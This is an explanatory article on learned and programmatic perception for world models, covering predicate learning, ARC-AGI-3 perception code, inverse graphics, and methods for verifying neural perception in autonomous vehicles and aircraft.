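1. A neural network gives each picture a discrete code. Training rewards codes from which the network can predict the next code, given the action, and can also tell which action connected two pictures. The distinct codes and the recorded actions between them form a graph.
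2. A constraint solver gives every code a row of yes-or-no values, the predicates, and gives every action its preconditions and effects. These must reproduce the recorded transitions. The solver also treats an action that never occurred from a given code as impossible there, but allows exceptions, since the action may simply not have been tried. Among the solutions that fit best, it prefers those with the fewest effects and preconditions.
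3. A second network learns to read the predicates directly from a picture.

The system extracts the predicates from a picture of the start and a picture of the goal, then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other.

| Task | Recorded transitions | States in the data | Learned predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical blocks, three stacking regions | 5,000 | 16 | 9 |
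| Simulated dinner table, five objects, seven placements | 12,000 | 101 | 35 |
| Real photographs of a dinner table | 3,000 | 71 | 35 |

Ajith and Chamzas checked the plans against the true transitions, and all of them succeeded on the blocks and the photographs. On the simulated table, success fell for longer plans, even though the learned rules reproduced every recorded transition. For the photographs, the first step had produced 111 codes for 71 real states, and the solver merged the duplicates. Searching the graph of codes directly succeeded in 93.5 per cent of cases, so the symbols helped somewhat.

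The system's vocabulary can be too small as well. In physics simulations, a robot arm sometimes left an object between two placements, a situation that had not appeared in training. The predicates became unreliable, and the system could not recover. In the 101 familiar states, the network read the predicates correctly at least 99.7 per cent of the time.

Other systems, such as VisualPredicator, add variables while they work. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes HUME, a household robot system that looks for missing knowledge when it can't find a way to reach a goal with its current model. If someone asks for a hot veggie burger, HUME translates the request into predicates and checks which objects and predicates its model lacks. A language model then proposes hypotheses, for instance that there is a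 plate in the second fridge, that the plate is orange, or that pressing a certain button turns on the kitchen light.

A hypothesis can come with a condition for testing it, such as standing at the open fridge. The planner chooses actions that make progress on the task and also test the hypotheses the plan depends on, and a VLM judges the results. If a hypothesis has no test condition, the system assumes it is true.

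The gaps a system can find depend on what prompts it to search for new variables. If the car on the icy road searched only when its model showed no way to reach its goal, it would never look for a new variable, because its model shows that it can reach its destination. A deterministic program that predicted "no skid" would be visibly wrong when the car skidded, which might lead the system to propose `icy`. A probabilistic program that predicts a skid in 20 per cent of cases already allows for skids, so no single skid counts as a failure.

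### Can people read the new symbols?

A language model wrote HUME's variables, so they have English names, while STRIPS-WM's have numbers. The English names may be easier to read, but they may also mislead. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned AI researchers about what he called "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a procedure UNDERSTAND suggests that the program understands something, and may come to believe it. McDermott advised calling it something like G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still persuade anyone that it implemented some part of understanding.

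His warning applies to every symbol in this pipeline, especially to names that a machine attaches afterwards. Debole and colleagues describe DN-CBM, a type of concept model that extracts anonymous features from a network and then uses another model to name them. Each name reflects a resemblance between a feature and a phrase. Choosing the names first does not remove the problem, because language models can propose concepts that are irrelevant or not visible in the images but still affect the decisions.

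The numbers STRIPS-WM uses to label its predicates are not misleading, but they leave all the interpretation to the reader. The counts in the table suggest one interpretation. Three regions with three possible heights make 9 positions, and five objects with seven placements make 35 pairs, so each predicate might represent whether a certain position is occupied or whether a certain object is in a certain place. The counts do not prove this, because many sets of predicates can satisfy the solver's constraints. Ajith and Chamzas note that their guarantees do not establish that the system has recovered the true structure of the task. For example, predicate 17 could be true when either the cup is on the left or the bowl is on the right, as long as the action rules allow it.

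Readers can look for the meaning of predicate 17 in the pictures where it is true and in the actions that switch it on or off. This is feasible for 35 predicates, but doing it for thousands would be a research project, and some of the predicates might match nothing that people have a word for.

McDermott's advice also suggests how to check an interpretation. One person writes down what predicate 17 is thought to mean without seeing the new pictures, and a second person uses only that definition to predict where the predicate is true. The two then compare these predictions with the network's answers. The pictures should include odd cases, such as a cup lying on its side or half hidden behind a bowl, because an interpretation that fits only tidy tables may be as wrong as "key" was for anything metal. Developers can run the same test on `has_key` or `wet`, though they may be tempted to skip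 it because the names are familiar.

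## Can perception itself be written as a readable program?

A neural network computes predicates like STRIPS-WM's number 17, so people have to work out what they mean from pictures. If *E* were a program, people could read the definitions instead. Researchers have tried two ways of writing perception as a program. Some write code that picks the objects out of an image. Others write a program that describes how scenes produce images, and then search for the scene that best explains a given image.

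### Facts and guesses on a game screen

OCAtari's developers knew which games they were writing extraction code for. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, the games that count for the official score are hidden, so the code has to work on screens its author has never seen. Each frame is a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The agent receives a list of legal actions but is not told the objects, rules or goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, divide the task much as the symbolic pipeline does. "State grounding" turns the grid into objects, variables and relations, and "mechanism discovery" finds the rules by which they change.

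The benchmark penalises wasted actions:

```
level score = min(1.15, (human actions / agent actions)²)
```

An agent that takes 20 actions on a level with a human baseline of 10 therefore scores 25 per cent. Actions taken only to find out what is on the screen also count towards the total.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes a perception program for these games that has no learned parameters and processes a frame in six steps.

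1. It treats the most common colour as background. Every connected patch of another colour becomes an object.
2. It matches each object with one from the previous frame, so that the object keeps its number. It looks first for an object with the same colour, shape and place, then for one that has moved, one that has changed colour and one that has changed shape. An object without a match gets a new number.
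3. It treats colours that cover more than 8 per cent of the frame as terrain, and groups the other cells into things such as bars, icons and multicoloured shapes. It assigns things at the edge of the screen to the status display.
4. It picks a likely player, the largest multicoloured thing of at least nine cells outside the status display, with a preference for squares. It also looks for a grid of tiles on which the player might move.
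5. It computes relations. These include the number of steps from the likely player to each thing, empty outlines and the objects that would fit inside them, and shapes that match after rotation, mirroring or enlargement.
6. It gives each thing points for eight possible roles, such as player, goal, lives and remaining moves, and picks the role with the most points.

The program then writes a briefing for the language model that plays the game. It lists the results of the fifth step as measured facts and the results of the sixth as guesses, and gives each guess a test that should take one action. Banwait calls this the Measured–Guessed Rule. The reasoning is that code can compute geometry exactly, but nobody can determine a role from a single frame, and a wrong role stated as fact can make the agent waste many actions.

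In the opening frame of a game called LS20, one of the facts was that an icon in the status display, turned 90 degrees and drawn at half the size, matches a blue shape inside a black box. One of the guesses was that a blue and orange square is the player. The suggested test was to press an arrow key and see whether the square moves one tile and the gauge drops. The agent pressed "up", and the square moved up one tile and the gauge lost two cells, which confirmed both the player and the gauge.

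The briefing gave the guess about the player a confidence of 80 per cent. The program divides an object's points for a role by one more than its total points, so an object with four points for one role and none for any other gets 4/5. Banwait set the points by hand, so the figure does not mean such guesses are right 80 per cent of the time.

### How well the guesses carried over

Banwait compared nine ways of presenting the opening frames of two games. An answer key written beforehand listed seven items for each frame, including the player, the goal and the winning plan, and each item was worth up to two points. A printout of the whole grid and its objects scored 3 out of 28. A list of role guesses with tests scored 20. A briefing that combined a map, measured facts and guesses scored 25 and used about a tenth as much text as the printout.

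The printout already contained every cell of the grid, so the improvement came from the interpretation the code added. Banwait developed and graded the presentations on the same two frames, and graded them without blinding, so the other 23 public games are a better test.

| Check on the 23 other games | Correct |
|---|---|
| Recovers every coloured cell from a screenshot | 23 of 23 games |
| Picks the right player, in keyboard games | 6 of 14 games |
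| Finds the gauge of remaining moves | 10 of 20 games |
| Picks things that respond to clicks | 7 of 29 things |
| Predicts correctly what the keys will do, from one frame | 1 of 16 games |

The role guesses were right 24 to 50 per cent of the time, and the forecasts were right 6 per cent of the time. The role rules encode habits of game designers, such as showing the number of moves left as a long bar at the edge of the screen, so they fail when a designer does something else.

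The perfect score in the first row shows only that the code can recover the coloured cells, which the benchmark already supplies as a grid, and not that the measured relations are right. Some of the "measured" lines also depend on guesses. The step counts start from the object guessed to be the player, and that guess was wrong in 8 of 14 keyboard games. They also assume that the player moves one tile at a time and cannot cross walls, which are rules of the game and not geometry. In an early version, an irregular gauge in the status display disrupted the fit of the tile grid, and every step count disappeared from the briefing. An accurate line would read "if object 10 is the player and moves one tile at a time, object 6 is six steps away".

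The tests often take more than one action. The agent can find the player by pressing a key, but to test a goal it must bring the right thing to it, and to test which icons show lives it must wait until it fails. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, an agent that would otherwise match it scores (10/11)², or about 83 per cent, if it spends one extra action on a test.

Banwait concludes that perception, not planning, limits agents on these games, but the evidence is weak. In a single-trial experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to finish the first level of LS20 in 200 to 300 actions when it received the grid as numbers. It finished in 12 to 24 actions with a picture, and in 6 with a picture, a description and the ability to run Python. With the briefing, Banwait's agent completed 138 of 183 levels in full runs on the 25 public games, down from 143 without it, but its average score rose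 from 59.4 to 63.5. The two runs also differed in other settings.

With the perception program switched on, Banwait's agent scored 16.53 on hidden games in an offline competition. The previous best version had scored 10.98, but the new one also changed how the agent stored and discarded its earlier notes. Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*), though perhaps on a different set of hidden games.

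Some programs for grid puzzles use no neural network. Case and Danger describe one in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It combines readable pattern-matchers with a search for the program that best compresses the examples. It scored 13.33 per cent on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of static puzzles. The best entry in this year's competition scored 91.25 per cent on the benchmark's private tasks.

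### Agents that write their own perception code

An agent can also write the extraction code while it plays. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, gave a coding agent empty Python templates for a model of the game. The agent fills in a function that turns a frame into a state, a transition program, a function that draws a state as a frame, and a planner. A separate program replays the recorded actions to check the model. In outline, the check works like this:

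```python
s = E(first_frame)
assert draw(s) == first_frame
for action, frame in recording:
    s = f(s, action)
    assert draw(s) == frame
```

*E* reads only the first frame. After that, *f* predicts every state, and each drawing must match the recorded frame cell by cell. If *E* misses an object, the drawing lacks it and the check fails. But the check cannot detect wrong names. Code that calls the player "box" and the box "player" throughout draws the same frames, as with the swapped switches.

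With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and averaged 58.12 per cent, while with the older GPT-5.4 it solved 8 and averaged 41.29 per cent.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) then tested which parts of the design mattered. One version of the agent was only required to keep a written description of the game. Another also had to keep an executable model, in any form. Further versions added regular prompts to simplify the model, and then fixed templates with the replay check. All versions could run Python at any time. The table shows average scores on the 25 public games, with one run per game in each setting.

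| Model and reasoning effort | Written description | Executable model | With simplification | With simplification, templates and replay check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The version with the replay check came first in every setting, though sometimes by less than two points. It also used about two to three times as many tokens, weighted by price, as the version with a written description. With GPT-5.5, requiring the agent to maintain an executable model lowered the score. Adding simplification prompts brought it back to about the level of the written description, and only the replay-check version was ahead at both effort levels. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed all 183 levels at its maximum effort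 with only a written description, taking 10,111 actions against a human total of 17,135. The replay-check version needed 7,758. Both models came out after the games became public, so they may have been trained on some of them.

The replay check is useful to an auditor even where it adds few points, because it produces a model whose drawings match every recorded frame. Rodionov's drawing function also accepts manual overrides for details the model cannot explain. The prompt calls these "modeling debt", and the checker reports each one as a warning. An override works like a side channel, but a reader can find it in the code and see which cells it sets.

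High scores don't require that kind of openness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 on semi-private games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that also preserves "opaque reasoning state" between requests. By December, Faisal reports, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 per cent with the standard set-up and 100 per cent with the adapter. Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2 per cent. The adapter also condenses long conversations and lets the model reuse earlier work, so the unreadable state may account for only part of the gap between the two set-ups.

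Even a model's symbolic notes can be hard to read. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, written in its own shorthand. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) welcomes this as a vindication of symbolic world models and quotes an example that begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…". ARC Prize explains that the entry records the level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of some mechanisms. An auditor would need a similar explanation for every entry, and would still have to find the hub on the screen.

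### Running a scene program backwards

Rodionov's check draws a state and compares it with a frame. For photographs, no drawing matches exactly, so the comparison has to be a matter of degree. Inverse graphics, also known as analysis by synthesis, uses probabilities for this. The programmer writes down how a scene comes about and how it produces an image:

```python
def scene():
    kind  = choose({"mug": 0.5, "bowl": 0.5})
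    place = random_position_on("table")
    image = add_noise(render(kind, place))
    return kind, place, image
```

Perception means finding the values of `kind` and `place` that explain a given image. Bayes' rule states how probable each scene *s* is after the observation *o*:

```
P(s | o) = P(o | s) × P(s) / Σ_s' P(o | s') × P(s')
```

`P(s)` is the prior, the probability of the scene before seeing the image. `P(o | s)` is the likelihood, the probability that the scene would produce this image. Dividing by the sum over all possible scenes makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1. A reader can look up what `mug` means, because the program contains the shape it draws for a mug.

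There are far too many possible scenes to try them all, so a neural network usually proposes a few. If the network proposes scene *s* with probability `q(s | o)`, the program gives each proposal an importance weight:

```
w(s) = P(o | s) × P(s) / q(s | o)
```

Suppose that, given an image, a network assigns probability 0.9 to "mug" and 0.1 to "bowl". The priors are equal, but the likelihood is 0.01 for a mug and 0.2 for a bowl, because a bowl would look much more like this image. For simplicity, this example ignores the object's position.

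| Kind | Network's probability | Prior | Likelihood | Weight of each proposal | Expected total from 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0056 | 0.5 |
| Bowl | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 10 |

The corrected probability of a mug is 0.5 / 10.5, or about 5 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the network, 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.2), so the correction has removed the network's bias towards mugs.

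This only works if the program draws enough proposals. With 10, the chance that none of them is a bowl is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, and the program then reports a mug with certainty. It takes 44 proposals to bring that chance below 1 per cent. If the network never proposes bowls, no number of proposals is enough.

The correction also depends on an accurate likelihood. If the object is a mug with a shiny glaze that the renderer cannot reproduce, the true scene gets a low likelihood, and the program replaces the network's correct answer with a wrong one. An engineer can at least find the error by rendering the mug and comparing it with the photograph.

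### From short programs to real scenes

Vikash Mansinghka and colleagues showed in 2013 that perception programs can be short. Their programs read distorted letters like those websites use to keep out bots, and found the shape of the road in images from a car's camera, with fewer than 20 lines of probabilistic code for each task.

3DP3, which Nishad Gothoskar and colleagues presented in 2021, represents a tabletop scene as a graph of which objects rest on which, and the shape of each object as a set of small cubes. An edge in the graph corresponds to a fact such as on(cup, table). For each candidate scene, a graphics program computes the depth image a camera would record, which gives the distance to each visible point, and a noise model scores how well it fits the measured image. Depth depends much less on lighting and paint than colour does, so the renderer can be simpler. Fast geometric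 methods propose object positions, neural detectors can add proposals, and a random search revises both the positions and the graph. On real images, 3DP3 estimated objects' positions and orientations more accurately than the neural systems it was compared with, especially when objects hid one another.

Two successors appeared in 2023. Bayes3D runs the search on a graphics card and learns the shapes of new objects from a few views. It has also been used with a real robot arm at a table. 3DNEL adds colour by comparing neural-network features of the image with features attached to each object's surface. On a standard set of real household scenes, it performed about as well as the best systems trained on simulated images and was more robust when objects were heavily hidden.

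3DNEL gains this accuracy by giving up some readability. A network that only proposes scenes can waste time or miss a possibility, but the weights correct for its bias toward some scenes. In 3DNEL a network also helps compute the likelihood, and nothing corrects its errors there. If its features respond to something other than the object's appearance, the error affects the result, and a reader will not find it in the program.

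VIGA, an earlier system by some of the researchers behind Schema, replaces the hand-written scene model with code that a neural model writes. A vision-language model (VLM) writes a program for a scene, looks at the graphics engine's rendering and revises the code, a process Zeng and colleagues describe as analysis by synthesis. The finished program is readable and can contain any shape the engine can draw. But a VLM judges whether the rendering matches, so there is no explicit likelihood that a person could check.

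### Kinds and purposes that the program lacks

Suppose the object on the table is a plant pot. The scene program can represent only mugs and bowls, with no option for anything else. The pot resembles neither, so the likelihoods might be 0.0001 for a mug and 0.002 for a bowl. Their ratio is the same as before, and Bayes' rule again gives 5 per cent for a mug and 95 per cent for a bowl.

The total probability of the image, the sum in Bayes' rule, can serve as a warning. It was 0.105 in the first case and is now 0.00105, a hundred times lower. Unusual lighting or a dirty lens can also lower it, so a low value shows that the program explains the image badly, but not why.

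The programmer can add a third kind, `unknown`, with a flexible shape, and a system like Bayes3D can learn that shape from a few views. The state then contains an object with a position and a shape but no name. Extraction code for game screens behaves similarly. Banwait's program can number a coloured patch that fits none of its eight roles, although it may instead wrongly assign it one of those roles. In all these cases, someone still has to extend the vocabulary.

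Another limit is that a scene program can't distinguish a diamond from a good photograph of one if its renderer produces the same image for both. The likelihoods are then equal, so the odds of a fake stay at their prior value. The program performs the same calculation as Christiano's formula for the labeller, with the programmer's beliefs in place of the labeller's. A reader can check whether the prior includes a photograph hung in front of the camera, which is impossible with a network trained on labels.

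Roles are harder still, because two objects with the same shape can have different ones. A toy key may be an exact copy of a real one, and a mug may hold pens. In ARC-AGI-3 games, both people and AI agents use analogies to work out what objects do. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) reports on 64 people who thought aloud while they played these games, and compares them with published records of AI agents. One player took an object for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games and dropped the idea after trying it. People drew on outside knowledge of this sort in 26 per cent of their games, and AI agents did so in 22 per cent of the games they won.

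Feedback corrected many wrong conclusions about the rules, but not all. Liu and colleagues found evidence of a correction for 11 of 15 such conclusions among people, and for 451 of 593 in the games that AI agents won. An agent can therefore win with a false belief about how the game works, as long as the belief never leads to a losing move.

Separating geometry from roles can still prevent some errors. Uber's software in Tempe erased an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. Banwait's program numbers objects before it assigns any roles, and an object keeps its number whatever role the program later gives it. A car that worked this way would have kept the record of the woman's steady sideways movement while its classification of her changed. But it would still have needed an assumption about what she was doing to predict that she would keep walking, and a car cannot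 safely test that assumption by driving on.

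## What can be specified, tested or guaranteed about the perception module?

An ambitious use of a readable world model is to prove that an AI system will not cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues call a system "guaranteed safe" if it has a quantitative guarantee based on three components. The world model describes how the system's actions affect the world. The safety specification states, in the world model's terms, which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

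In the symbolic pipeline, *f* can serve as the world model, and the specification can be a rule about the symbolic state, such as "the car never enters a square where `pedestrian` is true". The system that chooses actions can remain unreadable, because the verifier checks the actions it proposes. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety they would provide. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula containing neural networks that do the same job as *E*, supplying "learned bindings of certain human concepts to real physical states".

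### The larger of two numbers

A proof about *f* covers only the cases in which *E* has returned the right state. The total chance of harm has two parts:

```
P(harm) = P(harm | state right) × P(state right)
        + P(harm | state wrong) × P(state wrong)
        ≤ P(harm | state right) + P(state wrong)
```

The last line follows because no probability is greater than 1. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm on a car trip is at most one in a million if the state is right throughout, and suppose the state is wrong at some point on one trip in a thousand. The bound is then 0.000001 + 0.001 = 0.001001. Proving a limit of one in a billion instead would lower the bound only to 0.001000001, whereas halving the number of trips with perception errors would nearly halve it.

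The bound is pessimistic, because most wrong states do no harm. A car that mistakes a van for a lorry usually drives on safely. If only one in a thousand trips with a wrong state ended in harm, perception would add one in a million to the probability of harm. But that one-in-a-thousand rate can't be derived from a proof that assumes a correct state, so it has to be established separately. A state that omits something relevant, like the ice in the earlier example, must also count as wrong. The one-in-a-million figure is also reliable only if *f* matches the real world.

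### Errors that come in runs

Suppose *E* processes ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in one frame in a thousand. An engineer might program the car to treat the road as clear only after *E* detects no pedestrian in three frames in a row. If errors were independent, the probability of missing the pedestrian in all three would be 0.001³, or one in a billion. But the same network processes every frame, and successive frames show almost the same scene in the same light, so whatever causes an error in one frame will often cause an error in the next.

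Suppose instead that the errors come in runs of 100 frames, for example during ten seconds of glare. *E* is still wrong in one frame in a thousand, so there is one run in every 100,000 frames. Each run contains 98 sets of three successive frames, so *E* is wrong throughout about 98 in every 100,000 such sets. This is nearly a million times the rate calculated for independent errors.

Errors that come in runs also make error-free trips more likely. When a world model may be wrong at each of *n* steps, Dalrymple and colleagues discount a proof by the factor (1 − ε)^n. If perception errors are independent and ε = 0.001, that factor is practically zero over the 36,000 frames of an hour's drive. If the error rate is the same but errors come in runs of 100 frames that start at random, about 70 per cent of such drives have no error. An engineer therefore can't work out from the error rate per frame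 alone how many trips will include an error or how long the error will last.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, measured the effect of one shared cause of errors, lighting. They studied TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line on the ground. It estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of bright images but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones. In an equal mix of the two, the average error rate is 27.4 per cent, so three errors in a row would occur 2.1 per cent of the time if errors were independent. If errors are instead assumed to be independent only within each kind of light, the figure is 9.8 per cent in the dark and 4.9 per cent overall.

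Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate model for each lighting condition. They count how often the network gives each answer in each true state, and combine these frequencies with the controller and the aircraft's motion. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. They can use it to calculate the chance of straying too far from the centre line during a bright stretch followed by a dark one, and to bound that chance when the order of conditions is unknown. Within one condition, however, the model still treats each error as independent of the previous ones, so it would underestimate the danger from a smear on the lens that pushed fifty estimates in the same direction.

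### No formula for a pedestrian

Engineers could avoid these statistics if they could prove that *E* is correct. The theorem would look like this:

```
for every image x:  if Ped(x), then E(x) sets pedestrian to true
```

The image and *E* are both mathematically precise, since an image is a grid of numbers and *E* is a calculation on it. `Ped` is the hard part to write, because it must be true of exactly those grids that show a pedestrian, whatever the person's clothes and posture and whatever hides part of the body. Anyone who could write this formula could use it as the detector instead of a neural network.

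Breaking "pedestrian" into parts doesn't make it easier to specify. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that legs, a torso, arms and a head are each as hard to define over pixels as a pedestrian is. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from the dictionary definition "a person going on foot", suggests that "person" would express the intent better, and concludes that any non-mathematical definition will be ambiguous. It therefore treats the dataset as part of the specification, so the labellers' mistakes become part of the specification too.

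Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, asked what the specification of a module that distinguishes humans from other objects could be. They consider such specifications hard to write, and "perhaps even impossible" for tasks that amount to a version of the Turing test, where the standard is human judgement. Researchers have tried several ways around the missing formula:

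- They can prove robustness, meaning that small changes to an image do not change the answer. This needs no definition of a pedestrian, but a network can also be robustly wrong.
- They can train a second network to serve as `Ped`, as *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes for stop signs. Regulators might even supply such networks as references. The proof would then show that two networks agree, so it would miss any mistake they share.
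- They can include a simulator in the proof, as *CAMUS* (2019) proposes. The simulator's settings include the number and positions of the pedestrians, so `Ped` is known for every image it draws. The proof covers simulated pedestrians only.

Seshia and colleagues prefer to specify the whole system. In Seshia's *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (2021), the example is a car with automatic emergency braking:

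```
G ( dist(car, object) > Δ )
```

*G* means "at all times", so the car must always stay more than a distance Δ from the object. The formula does not mention the network's inputs or outputs, and it helps engineers decide which perception errors matter. In one analysis, some misclassified images were harmless because of where the object was, while another was hazardous. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same approach. But to prove that the car keeps its distance, engineers must still assume some relation between the network's reports and the actual distance.

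### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a precise assumption about how far the module's report may differ from the truth. Engineers then prove that the controller is safe for every report within that range. Suppose a car needs 8 metres to stop behind a stationary vehicle, and the contract allows the estimated distance to be wrong by up to 2 metres. A controller that brakes when the estimate reaches 12 metres starts braking when the true distance is at least 10 metres, so it is safe for any error the contract allows.

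Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give the general definition. In slightly simplified notation, a contract *M* must meet two conditions:

```
Conformance:  E(x, e) is in M(x)     for every safe state x and condition e
Correctness:  f(x, g(y)) is safe     for every such x and every y in M(x)
```

Here *x* is the true state, *e* stands for conditions such as fog and light, M(x) is the set of reports the contract allows, and *g* is the controller. "Safe" means within a set of states where the controller can keep the system indefinitely. If conformance and correctness both hold, the system never leaves that set. Engineers can prove correctness because it doesn't involve the neural network. For a large network, they can only test conformance on samples.

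*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. A neural network finds certain points on the runway, and a geometric calculation then gives the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from touchdown and must stay inside a narrowing corridor. The researchers varied the surrounding brightness and the sun's angle.

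Their algorithm compares the network's estimates with the true positions and learns a contract, which gives the typical estimate for each true position and a radius around it. It then calculates everywhere the aircraft could go if its estimates stayed within the contract. If the aircraft could leave the corridor, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes the lighting conditions with the worst estimates and tries again. After 12 rounds, it had a set of conditions for which every path allowed by the contract stayed in the corridor. Li and colleagues also tested a drone that flies through a series of gates in varying fog and light.

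| | Aircraft landing | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sampled estimates within the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Simulations in the accepted conditions that met the requirement | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Share of estimates within the contract in those simulations | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Simulations in other conditions that broke the requirement | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The method was good at finding dangerous conditions, including one the researchers had not expected. In nearly normal daylight, the sun at certain angles made the runway too bright for the network to find the points, although the same sun helped in dimmer surroundings.

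The theorem requires every estimate to fall within the contract, but about 410 of the roughly 30,000 estimates from the 30 landings fell outside it, an average of 14 per landing. One aircraft left the region that the algorithm had calculated, although it stayed in the corridor. The evidence that these landings were safe therefore comes mostly from the tests, and the proof shows how much error the controller can tolerate.

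Higher conformance is expensive to demonstrate. Li and colleagues use a standard inequality that gives the number of independent samples needed to estimate a rate to within γ, with a chance δ of being misled:

```
n = ln(1/δ) / (2γ²)
```

With γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this gives about 34,500 samples, and Li and colleagues used 40,000. To show with the same confidence that a module errs less than once in a million cases, testers would need about 6.9 million independent samples without an error, and they would have to know the true state in each one. The result would apply only as long as conditions in use match those in the test, a limitation that Li and colleagues acknowledge.

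Miao and colleagues use a contract while the system is running. The car doesn't know its true state, but it can work out which states could have produced the current report and act as if the most dangerous of them were real. They trained a network on 5,000 examples to estimate this set of states. They tested the method on a simulated car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from a car ahead, in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With the true state from the simulator, all 54 runs were safe. With learned perception, the nine runs in clear weather were safe, but all 45 in fog and rain ended in a collision or a lane departure. Acting on the most dangerous possible state made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened the successful trips by 2.8 per cent on average. In the other 12, the estimated set did not contain the true state.

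Contracts suit distances and angles, where "close to the truth" has a clear meaning, but they are much harder to apply to categories. If a contract allows *E* to miss a pedestrian completely, the car must always drive as though somebody might be there, even when *E* reports an empty road. If it doesn't allow this, engineers have to show that *E* never misses anyone, which is the theorem they could not state. Contracts also cover only the listed conditions, such as fog and light, and Miao and colleagues assume that experts will name the important ones.

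### Trusting learned perception less

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, doubt that anyone can justify strong confidence in learned perception. In their field, a critical component may have to fail less than once in a billion demands, and engineers reach such figures by understanding the component almost completely, not just by testing it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to limit the damage a learned component can do. A guard, written as ordinary software, checks the system's actions and overrides dangerous ones.

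For some systems, this is enough. If a drone is safe anywhere inside a permitted block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can detect when it is about to leave and steer it back. A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard needs the positions of pedestrians. If it gets them from the same *E* as the planner, it checks every action against the same possibly wrong state. In the symbolic pipeline, a verifier that checks plans with *f* has this problem.

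Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements. The main ones are:

| Arrangement | How far engineers can justify trust in it |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and learned actions, no guard | Not at all |
| A guard that uses the planner's own state | Not at all, because both share perception errors |
| A guard with its own learned perception | Not at all without comparing the two states |
| Several different perception systems that build one state, plus a guard | Weakly |
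| A conventional backup with a simple sensor, such as radar with emergency braking | Strongly, for the dangers it covers |
| The last two together | Strongly, with fewer abrupt interventions by the backup |

The simple backup brakes hard, sometimes for no reason, and misses many kinds of accident. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that existing emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against sideways collisions at junctions. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several backups, each for a narrow situation such as motorway driving, with a simple detector to choose between them. They would also put a safety system between the planner and the backup to detect objects without classifying them and surround each with a generous margin. If the planner took an object ahead for a cardboard box and prepared to drive over it, the safety system would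 detect only an obstruction and change lanes before the backup had to brake.

Bloomfield and Rushby disagree somewhat with Dalrymple and colleagues about how strong a guarantee redundancy provides. If two detectors, say a camera and a lidar, each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail once in 100 million. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this calculation as one way to obtain stronger bounds. Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic, because engineers have no feasible way to confirm independence at that level. Some scenes are hard for every detector, and Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels, as happened in the Cruise accident.

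In the longer term, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) hope for perception that works from the model to the image. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, they propose that a car predict what its sensors should detect and correct its model when the prediction fails, which resembles running a scene program backwards. If a vehicle the car has been tracking suddenly disappears, the system should look for an explanation, such as a white truck in front of it that blends in with the clouds, instead of deleting the vehicle.

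### Practical audits

Developers can learn a good deal about *E* without a complete specification. For example, they can compare runs from the oracle state with runs from the perceived state, as Miao and colleagues did, although this won't reveal any category that both states lack.

Another audit measures accuracy separately for each symbol and each condition. An average over all symbols can be high when *E* is nearly perfect on `road` but poor on `pedestrian`, and TaxiNet's average would not show its weakness in the dark. Auditors should also report how long errors last, since ten wrong frames in a row can be much worse than ten scattered ones.

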